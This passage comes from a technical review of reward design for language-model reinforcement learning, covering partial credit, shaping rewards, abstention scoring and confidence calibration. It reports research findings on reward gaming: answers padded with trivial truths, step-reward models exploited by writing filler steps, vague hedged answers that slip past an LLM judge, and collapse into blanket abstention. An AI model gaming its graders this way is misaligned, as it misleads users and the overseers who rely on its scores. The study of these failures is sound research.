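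GRPO can blur these differences when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the first of two responses meets neither of two criteria. If the second response meets one, the advantages are −1 and +1. If it meets both, they are still −1 and +1, so meeting the second criterion adds nothing. Liu and colleagues normalise each criterion separately before adding them, which gives −2 and +2 when the second response meets both. This keeps more information but doesn't reliably favour hard parts. In a large group, meeting a criterion that responses meet with probability p raises the advantage by 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), before any further rescaling. An easy criterion with p = 0.9 therefore adds 3.3, while a harder one with p = 0.2 adds 2.5.

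### When easy parts outnumber hard ones

A reward for the share of tests passed gives every test equal weight, so it mostly measures easy tests when most of the tests are easy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this effect cardinality bias in *Beyond Binary*. They looked at a collection of programming problems and the programs that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote for them before training. For 53% of the problems, more than nine-tenths of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the programs passed each one.

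A test that every program passes does no harm under GRPO, because it adds the same amount to every score and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. Easy tests cause trouble when some programs fail them. Suppose a problem has 95 tests that programs pass 90% of the time and five that they pass 10% of the time. Each test has the same variance, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so if the results are independent, the easy tests account for 95% of the variance in scores. A program that passes all five hard tests but fails ten easy ones scores 0.90, while one that passes every easy test and no hard one scores 0.95.

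Wang and colleagues divide each test's weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate. In this example, that would give the 95 easy tests together about the same weight as the five hard ones. Another factor, exp(−αρ), reduces the weight of tests with a high pass rate ρ, and a larger α reduces it more. They also add an all-or-nothing reward for passing the whole suite, because even in a well-weighted sum, passing one test can make up for failing another.

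### How long a list or answer should be

In an open-ended answer, the model also chooses how many items to include. If each right item adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts c, the guessing threshold applies to each item separately, so including an item raises the expected reward only if its probability p of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). With no penalty, a model should list everything that has any chance of being right, which is a form of hedging. If its candidates have chances of 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, it should list all five at c = 0, three at c = 1 and two at c = 3.

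Other rules set the threshold differently, and some make it depend on what the answer already contains.

| Reward | One more claim is worth adding if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 for each right claim, no penalty | 0 |
| 1 for each right claim, −c for each wrong one | c ÷ (1 + c) |
| 1 for the whole answer if no claim is wrong | no value: adding a claim never helps |
| 1 for each claim if none is wrong, otherwise 0 | n ÷ (n + 1), with n claims already included |
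| Share of claims that are true | the expected share so far |

When one error voids the answer, an answer with ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be correct, earns the reward 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With nine claims it earns the reward 63% of the time, and with 50 claims only 8%. An answer with no claims, such as "I don't know", always earns it. This incentive to say less disappears if the checker also compares the answer with a complete list of what it must contain. Unit tests check for required content to the extent that they cover the specification, because a program that omits a tested feature fails.

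Rewarding each claim in an error-free answer, as in the fourth row, gives the model a reason to say more, but only up to a limit. After n claims, adding another puts the n points already earned at risk, which works like a penalty of n for being wrong. A model that is 95% sure of each claim should stop at 19 claims, and one that is 80% sure should stop at four.

When the score is the share of claims that are true, a model can raise it by padding its answer with obvious claims or dropping its less certain ones. If eight of ten claims are true, adding a trivial truth raises the share from 80% to 9 ÷ 11, or 82%. Adding a useful claim with a 75% chance of being true lowers the share on average. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that Biden is a human.

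Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined three terms to counter these incentives:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of true claims, T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ set the weights. The first term is close to the share of true claims. The 1 added to its denominator prevents division by zero, but it also makes stating only one safe fact less rewarding, since a single true claim scores 0.50 while 50 true claims score 0.98. The second term rewards detail, but each additional true claim adds less than the one before. If an answer has eight true claims out of ten, then without the detail term another claim is worth adding if its chance of being true is above 73%. With the detail term, λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, that threshold falls to about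 65%.

A bonus for detail also rewards true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model that had little information about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes answered a question about him with many correct facts about immigration law. The third term counters this by comparing the answer as a whole with an answer from the model before training.

Some systems reward each step of a model's reasoning, using scores from a second model called a process reward model. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their sum is 2.0, and adding two useless steps that also score 0.9 raises it to 3.8. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores led a model to write preliminary thinking steps and never solve the problem. They replaced the sum with the lowest score, which stays at 0.2 however many good steps the model adds. The minimum behaves much like a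 conjunction, but it also favours saying less, because deleting the bad step would raise the score to 0.9 even if the solution needed some version of that step.

### When every attempt fails

Additive credit can help most on hard tasks, where groups often contain no full success. If each response fully succeeds with probability p, a group of G responses contains at least one full success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ.

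| Success rate per response | Chance of a success among 16 responses | Among 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

When a model succeeds 1% of the time, it learns nothing from about 85% of groups of 16 responses, because all 16 fail. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), 1,000 steps of training on an all-or-nothing reward raised a model's success on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%, but success on a harder puzzle rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. These models generate video rather than text, but the same arithmetic applies. Sampling more responses helps but takes more compute. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) found that going from 16 to 64 responses improved results in every setup tested, though models did even better if they had first trained with the help of reference solutions.

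Full success is rare on tasks with many parts, even when each part is fairly easy. If a task has ten independent parts and a response satisfies each one 60% of the time, it satisfies all ten only 0.6% of the time, and about 9% of groups of 16 responses contain a complete success. If the reward were the share of parts satisfied, scores would differ within nearly every group.

A designer might switch rewards during training because the conjunctive rate rises as the model improves. With ten equal parts, additive credit always rewards each part at a rate of 0.10. The conjunctive rate is 0.6⁹, or 0.01, when each part succeeds 60% of the time, and 0.63 when each succeeds 95% of the time. The two rates are equal at about 77%. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives credit for each test passed for the first 100 steps, then switches to an all-or-nothing reward. This gave faster and steadier progress on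 the tasks it studied. Li and colleagues tried a similar schedule on ordinary programming problems and found no clear advantage.

Scores that vary between attempts can still favor the wrong ones. A slow brute-force program that is useless as a starting point might pass most tests, while a sound program with a small bug might fail nearly all of them. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested methods that included denser rewards on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved, and none of them worked. Adding easier problems to the training set worked, even though the reward was still based on the final outcome. The lack of a learning signal is therefore a reason to change something about the training, but not necessarily the reward.

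### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem long before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

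γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, or 1 if there is none. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the idea with a bicycle that loses one point per step and gains 100 at its goal. Suppose the designer adds three points for each step toward the goal but subtracts nothing for steps back. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle earns more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by three with each step forward, stepping back loses those three points and the round trip loses two points overall, as it did originally. A similar problem occurred in a 1998 experiment by Jette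 Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, where a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving toward its goal but not penalized for moving away circled its starting point.

The method works because the intermediate potentials cancel. Without a discount, the extra rewards over N steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the model does, so it can't affect the choice of policy, but the final potential Φ(s_N) can. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and one worth 100 with a potential of 10. With no discount, the worthless ending has the higher shaped total, 1,000 against 110. The potential must therefore be zero wherever an attempt ends.

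For a language model, the state can be the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, as in *Length Value Model* (2026), or an agent's progress through a task, as in *HarnessMDP* (2026). A useful potential would be the model's chance of finishing correctly from that state.

Credit for the share of tests passed doesn't meet the condition. Compared with an all-or-nothing reward, it adds 0.8 to a program that passes eight of ten tests and never takes the 0.8 back. That is a final potential of 0.8, where the theorem requires zero. A fully correct program still earns the most under both rewards, so the best policy stays the same if the model can always write one. The problem arises when the model has to choose between a safe approach and a risky one:

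| Approach | Share of tests passed | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes 8 of 10 tests | 0.80 | 0 |
| Passes all 10 tests 30% of the time, otherwise 2 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The share-of-tests reward favours the approach that never produces a correct program.

The theorem also limits what a designer can do under GRPO. If the algorithm uses only the total reward for each response, potential-based rewards add the same −Φ(s₀) to every response to a prompt, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Such rewards can't rank one failed program above another, so they can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. Any score that does rank failed responses by their totals must violate the theorem's condition, so its usefulness depends on whether the ranking is good.

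Designers of step rewards often use partial safeguards. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models could get very high total rewards by repeating unnecessary steps, and it limited the total by using the difference between adjacent steps' scores as the reward. A one-time bonus also prevents endless repetition, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such a bonus can still change which course of action scores best.

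### Predictions for the training experiments

Additive credit should make open-ended answers longer when extra material can earn points with little or no penalty. Scores on easy parts should rise before scores on hard parts and the rate of complete success. Both effects should be weaker if the reward groups easy parts with hard ones or penalizes irrelevant material. A reward for the share of claims that are true is an exception. It could lead to either padding or very short answers, depending on whether the model finds it easier to add trivial truths or to drop uncertain claims.

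With all-or-nothing credit, the model should learn slowly or not at all on tasks it almost never completes. If a single error forfeits the whole reward and omissions aren't penalized, answers should become shorter. If giving no answer also counts as error-free, the model should abstain more. For coding tasks, a test suite that covers everything the program has to do should remove the incentive to shorten answers, but learning should still be slow.

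## Training experiments on abstention: two-valued against three-valued rewards

In theory, a reward that scores "I don't know" as a failure teaches a model to guess. Several research groups have trained models to test whether this happens and whether giving abstention its own score prevents it. The best-controlled experiments keep the model and questions the same and change only the score for "I don't know". In this section, partial credit means credit for answering "I don't know".

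### Abstention after training on correctness alone

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. They then tested the models on problems with no definite answer. One problem describes a list of consecutive whole numbers with one number erased, but doesn't say where the list starts. A model rewarded only for correctness assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

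After training, all four models abstained less often, and did so on at most 2% of the altered competition problems, although the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1.

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics: abstention after correctness-only training | With 10% unanswerable problems | Unanswerable factual questions: abstention after correctness-only training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
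|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

The reward in the second run still had only two values, so a two-valued reward can teach abstention if someone labels the questions that call for it. A manual check found that about 87% of the altered problems were properly unanswerable, so some of the labels were wrong. The three larger models lost some accuracy on solvable problems, including 2 to 5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. All the solvable test problems were mathematical, so we can't tell whether the models that abstained on unanswerable factual questions would also have abstained on answerable ones.

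Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report a similar loss in *AbstentionBench*, a test with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on verifiable correctness, made the model abstain on fewer of the questions that called for it. Their better-known result, a 24% average drop in abstention among reasoning models, is weaker evidence about rewards because it comes from two models that learned by imitating other models' written reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning themselves.

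The models may still be able to detect that a problem has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but do not indicate this in their responses. That would help explain why including a small share of unanswerable problems in training had such a large effect.

Abstention also disappears on questions that do have answers. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on short factual questions from Natural Questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstention fell from 6% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 33% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Wrong answers rose from 45% to 63% in Qwen. In Llama they fell from 55% to 44%, even though it no longer abstained, because it answered many more questions correctly.

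### A separate score for "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues compared two-valued and three-valued rewards directly. They trained the same Llama and Qwen models on factual questions from the CRAG collection, with and without retrieved documents. An abstention scored −1 under the two-valued reward, the same as a wrong answer, and 0 under the three-valued one. Each cell below shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on CRAG, rounded to whole numbers.

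| Model | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 40 / 45 / 15 | 43 / 57 / 0 | 39 / 16 / 45 |
| Llama, with documents | 49 / 44 / 8 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 57 / 19 / 24 |
| Qwen, no documents | 31 / 48 / 21 | 35 / 65 / 0 | 25 / 9 / 66 |
| Qwen, with documents | 49 / 38 / 13 | 54 / 45 / 1 | 50 / 17 / 32 |

The last two columns differ only in the score for abstaining, which is good evidence that this score caused the difference in results. For Llama with documents, the three-valued reward halved the errors but lowered accuracy by about four points. For Qwen without documents, it removed most of the errors but also more than a quarter of the correct answers. The extra abstentions came mostly on hard questions. On a subset where almost no method produced correct answers, Llama abstained 84.5% of the time after three-valued training, but after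 two-valued training it answered nearly every question wrongly.

Under the two-valued reward, an abstention never gets a positive advantage, so training can only make it less likely. Wrong answers never get one either, but the model often can't distinguish them from correct ones in advance, so rewarding correct answers tends to increase how many questions it attempts. Under the three-valued reward, Wei and colleagues found that abstention rose over training in groups without a correct answer and fell in groups with one.

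They also varied the score for abstaining, using Llama with documents. As the score increased from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, abstention rose from 15% to 24% to 34% and wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. Correct answers barely changed at first, from 58% to 57%, but then fell to 51%.

The evidence on larger models is less direct, because Wei and colleagues compared them only with the same models before training. With the three-valued reward, wrong answers fell from 27% to 18% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 26% to 17% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with little change in accuracy. Some of this improvement could come from training in general rather than from the score for abstaining.

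### Changing the penalty or the credit

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained Qwen3-1.7B six times, each time with a different penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earned 1 and an abstention earned 0. They call this method Reinforced Hesitation. The training set had 80,000 puzzles, about a third of them hard, in which the model had to work out which inhabitants of an island always lie and which always tell the truth. The model rarely abstained at first, and about 40% of its responses ran past the length limit.

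| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | about 0% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 3% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 66% | 0.6% | about 33% |
| 10 | about 59% | under 1% | about 40% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

(The figures for penalties of 0 and 5 follow from the models' average scores when the researchers regraded their answers with different penalties.)

Even a penalty of 1 removed most of the errors, and the resulting model abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles but only 10% of easy ones. It had not lost the ability to solve the puzzles. When the researchers asked it again after each abstention, up to 64 attempts, it solved 92.5% and got about 7% wrong. The model trained without a penalty solved about 85% and gained nothing from this procedure, because it never abstained.

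The runs differed in more than the penalty. Responses that were too long or badly formatted lost an extra amount equal to half the penalty, so a higher penalty also discouraged long reasoning. The run with no penalty also used slightly different training settings. Neither difference seems likely to explain the whole pattern.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) scored correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1, and varied the score r for abstaining. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above (1 + r) ÷ 2. They trained two small models on about 8,000 medical exam questions with four options plus "I Don't Know". Before training, with that option available, Granite-3.3-2B answered 45% of questions correctly and 49% incorrectly, and abstained on 7%. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 65%, 27% and 7%.

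| Score for abstaining | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

These results fit the theory well. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so when abstaining scores −0.5, it is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. When abstaining scores 0, the threshold for answering was slightly above Granite's overall accuracy and well below Qwen's, and Granite abstained far more often. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than about 10 points mean little.

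Open-ended mathematics gave a different result. Granite almost never abstained on these problems before training, and never did after training with a score of −0.25, when it got 66% right and 34% wrong. Because the model produced almost no abstentions to reward, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on examples with a random 30% of the answers changed to "I don't know", then used reinforcement learning with a score of −0.5. After this training, the model abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, correct answers fell by 31 percentage points and errors fell by 8.

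### When a model stops answering altogether

Granite at a score of 0.3 and the puzzle model at a penalty of 20 both ended up abstaining on everything. Gao and colleagues found that this can also happen with the ordinary rewards of +1, 0 and −1. On Natural Questions, their Llama model abstained increasingly often from the start of training while its accuracy fell. When each update used 64 questions, it soon abstained every time. Every response then received the same score, so learning stopped. With larger batches, the model avoided a complete collapse but still lost accuracy early on.

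The cause lies in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose such a group has w wrong answers, which score −L, and a abstentions, which score 0. Then

mean = −L × w ÷ (a + w)

standard deviation = L × √(a × w) ÷ (a + w)

advantage of abstaining = (0 − mean) ÷ standard deviation = √(w ÷ a)

The penalty L cancels out, so a single abstention among eight responses always gets an advantage of √7, about 2.65. Gao and colleagues sampled groups of eight responses from their models. Among the groups that affect abstention, those with no correct answer were the most common. Training therefore pushed the models toward abstaining before they could become more accurate.

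The penalty made such a difference to the puzzle model partly because it still matters under GRPO in groups that include correct answers. If a group has c correct answers as well as w wrong ones, abstaining gets a positive advantage only if L × w is greater than c. In other words, the success rate of the group's attempts, c ÷ (c + w), must be below the guessing threshold, L ÷ (1 + L).

| Group of eight responses | Penalty 1 | Penalty 5 | Penalty 20 |
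|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions: advantage of abstaining | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions: advantage of abstaining | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions: advantage of a correct answer | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the mixed group, training discourages abstaining at a penalty of 1 and encourages it at a penalty of 5. At a penalty of 20, abstaining is worth almost as much as a correct answer. The effect of the penalty therefore depends on how often the model's groups contain a correct answer. With multiple-choice questions they very often do, since even eight blind guesses among four options include a correct one 90% of the time. This may be why the score for abstaining had such a clear effect in Jha and colleagues' experiment.

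*Honesty over Accuracy* used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty matters in every group. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is 0.75 when the penalty is 1 and 15 when the penalty is 20.

At a penalty of 10, the puzzle model nearly collapsed, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but it recovered and this rate later fell to about 10%. It probably recovered because it was still attempting a few. If each response has a 3% chance of being an attempt, about 22% of groups of eight contain at least one, and attempts at easy puzzles are usually correct. On hard puzzles, where attempts mostly failed, abstention stayed above 95%.

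A checker that is too strict can cause the same failure by marking correct answers wrong. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that judged answers with a simple rule-based checker, Llama abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. With the original judge, the same three-valued reward had produced a useful model.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Gao and colleagues made the score for abstaining depend on the group of eight responses. If at least one is correct, abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, it scores +1. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar, but they labelled questions as beyond the model before training began. This didn't improve on the plain three-valued reward. They suggest that these labels became outdated as the model learned.

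The new reward doesn't remove the original problem. In a group with no correct answer, abstaining still scores higher than being wrong, and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages as before. Gao and colleagues therefore added a first stage in which half the questions use a two-valued reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, groups without a correct answer have no effect. The second stage uses the new reward for every question. The table shows the results for Llama on Natural Questions.

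| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Two-valued reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| New reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Both stages, with the two-valued reward for all of the first | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |

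Most of the improvement comes from the first stage, since the new reward on its own does little better than the fixed one. In the last row, the model never abstained after a first stage based entirely on correctness, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

Gao and colleagues describe the full method as reducing errors while maintaining accuracy. This is true compared with the untrained model, but the two-valued reward produced nearly 14 points more correct answers than the full method did. The full method also favors riskier guesses than the fixed reward does. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, 83% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer, and in all of those groups the method penalizes abstaining as heavily as an error. The fixed reward favors abstaining whenever the chance is below 50%.

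Whether the new method is better therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On the score Wei and colleagues use, where a wrong answer cancels out a correct one, Llama gets 26.0 with the new method and 23.4 with the fixed reward. Qwen does better with the fixed reward, getting 6.8 compared with 2.1 for the new method. On Gao and colleagues' score, which penalizes excessive abstention more, the new method does better for both models.

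The method also depends on the training questions and the group size. When trained on questions that the untrained model got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong, probably because training included too few groups in which every attempt failed. With groups of four responses instead of eight, abstention rose to 57%, since a smaller group is less likely to include a correct answer that the model can sometimes produce.

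When Gao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention, training encouraged ambiguous responses. The judge could count these as correct if they happened to contain the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't, so hedging with a vaguer answer avoided the penalty for errors. The researchers dealt with this by first searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining responses to the judge.

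*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed scores of +1, 0 and −1 but changes the advantages. After GRPO computes them, the method adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of the group's attempts that were correct. This discourages abstaining when more than half the attempts are correct and encourages it when fewer are. Putting the same adjustment into the reward would also change the group's mean reward and weaken the training signal from rare correct answers. When the researchers tried that, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

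TIAR adds a full point to the advantage of abstaining when every attempt fails, where the pressure to abstain was already strongest, so it doesn't directly fix the collapse. Its measured benefits are also small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 656 questions and tested it on AbstentionBench, using a score that penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions. TIAR beat the fixed three-valued reward on 17 of 31 question sets in a single training run. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would win at least 17 by chance more than a third of the time.

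## Training experiments on stated confidence: correctness alone against scoring rules

A probability next to every answer is more useful than an abstention, which shows only that the model's chance of being right fell below some threshold. Given a probability, readers can apply their own thresholds. The experiments in this section train models to state this probability, and partial credit here means credit for well-judged confidence.

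### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues ran the comparison that later papers build on. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the needed paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to rely on memory or guess.

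One copy of the model trained on correctness alone. The other trained on correctness minus the Brier penalty, a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The RLCR copy wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1.

They also tried three ways of getting a confidence figure from the correctness-only model without asking it for one. The first was a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model had answered correctly. The second was a linear probe, a much simpler predictor based on the correctness-only model's internal activations. The third was the average probability the correctness-only model gave to the words of its answer. They tested on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, science,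 common sense and mathematics.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
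| Correctness only, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only, word probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR had the best calibration, slightly ahead of the classifier, and needed no second model. The correctness-only model still had some information about when it was wrong, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it. On HotpotQA, its word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did.

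The result was closer on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, the model rewarded for correctness alone got 72.9% right with an ECE of 0.26, and the RLCR model got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.10. The classifier also had an ECE of 0.10, and it was better than RLCR at picking out wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched that 0.78 when the model was first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, but accuracy on unfamiliar tests then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

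One weakness of the comparison is that the correctness-only model never wrote a confidence during training. At test time, the researchers added an unfinished sentence to its response, and the model filled in the number. Some of RLCR's advantage could therefore come from practice at stating confidence, or from its written analysis of uncertainty. The analysis explains only a little of the advantage. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing the analysis from RLCR raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Tan and colleagues gave all their models practice by having them state a confidence under every reward tested, and correctness alone still produced the most overconfident models.

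### Does correctness-only training harm calibration?

Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but in their table it worsened expected calibration error (ECE) only on unfamiliar tasks and improved it on the trained task, HotpotQA. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the model's average confidence rose from about 93% to 100% on both kinds of test. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 23 points, and grew on the unfamiliar tests, where accuracy barely changed.

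Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC* with their own training runs, mostly on mathematics. The table shows ECE before and after correctness-only training.

| Experiment | Trained task | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
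| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.54 → 0.43 | 0.49 → 0.60 |

On the trained task, ECE fell in seven of the eight runs. The exception was a model whose accuracy rose by less than two points. On unfamiliar tests, ECE rose in seven of the eight runs, though in some by only 0.01. The three largest rises came in runs where accuracy on those tests fell by four to six points. Training therefore harms calibration mainly on unfamiliar tests, and the harm varies a lot from model to model.

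Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, say that correctness-only training causes calibration to degenerate. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured its confidence from the probabilities of its words. Averaged over five test sets, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.25, but a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.36. (By their printed formula, this measure cannot exceed ECE, so they presumably averaged over only the answers in those bins.) The model became more accurate overall but more overconfident where it was already overconfident.

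Confidence rises under a correctness-only reward even though the reward doesn't depend on confidence. Ma and colleagues argue that this happens because the best policy under such a reward puts all its probability on a single right response. But a policy that spreads its probability over several right responses scores just as well. The argument also concerns the probabilities of words, which need not match the confidence number that a model writes.

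### Knowing which answers are wrong

RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests combines overconfidence on some tests with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the HotpotQA-trained model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. With accuracy that low, most of the gap must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, which must be mostly underconfidence. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it stated nearly 100% confidence on every question and the questions happened to be easy.

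An overconfident model can lower its ECE by stating lower confidence on every answer. Lee and Lee checked this with their own method, RL-ARC. The model writes two numbers, its confidence a in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning. In addition to the Brier penalty, the reward falls by 0.4 × (a − r)² for a right answer and 0.15 × r² for a wrong one. These penalties are meant to make the model's doubts about its reasoning lower its confidence in the answer, although the training data don't label whether the reasoning was sound.

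On unfamiliar tests, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.16, 0.17 and 0.19 with the three base models trained on mathematics, compared with 0.20, 0.22 and 0.28 for RLCR. Some of that gain may arise because RL-ARC's extra reward terms slightly lower the stated confidence that maximizes expected reward, which helps if the model is overconfident. For example, if the true chance of being right is 60%, the expected reward is highest when the model states 57% for the answer and 46% for the reasoning.

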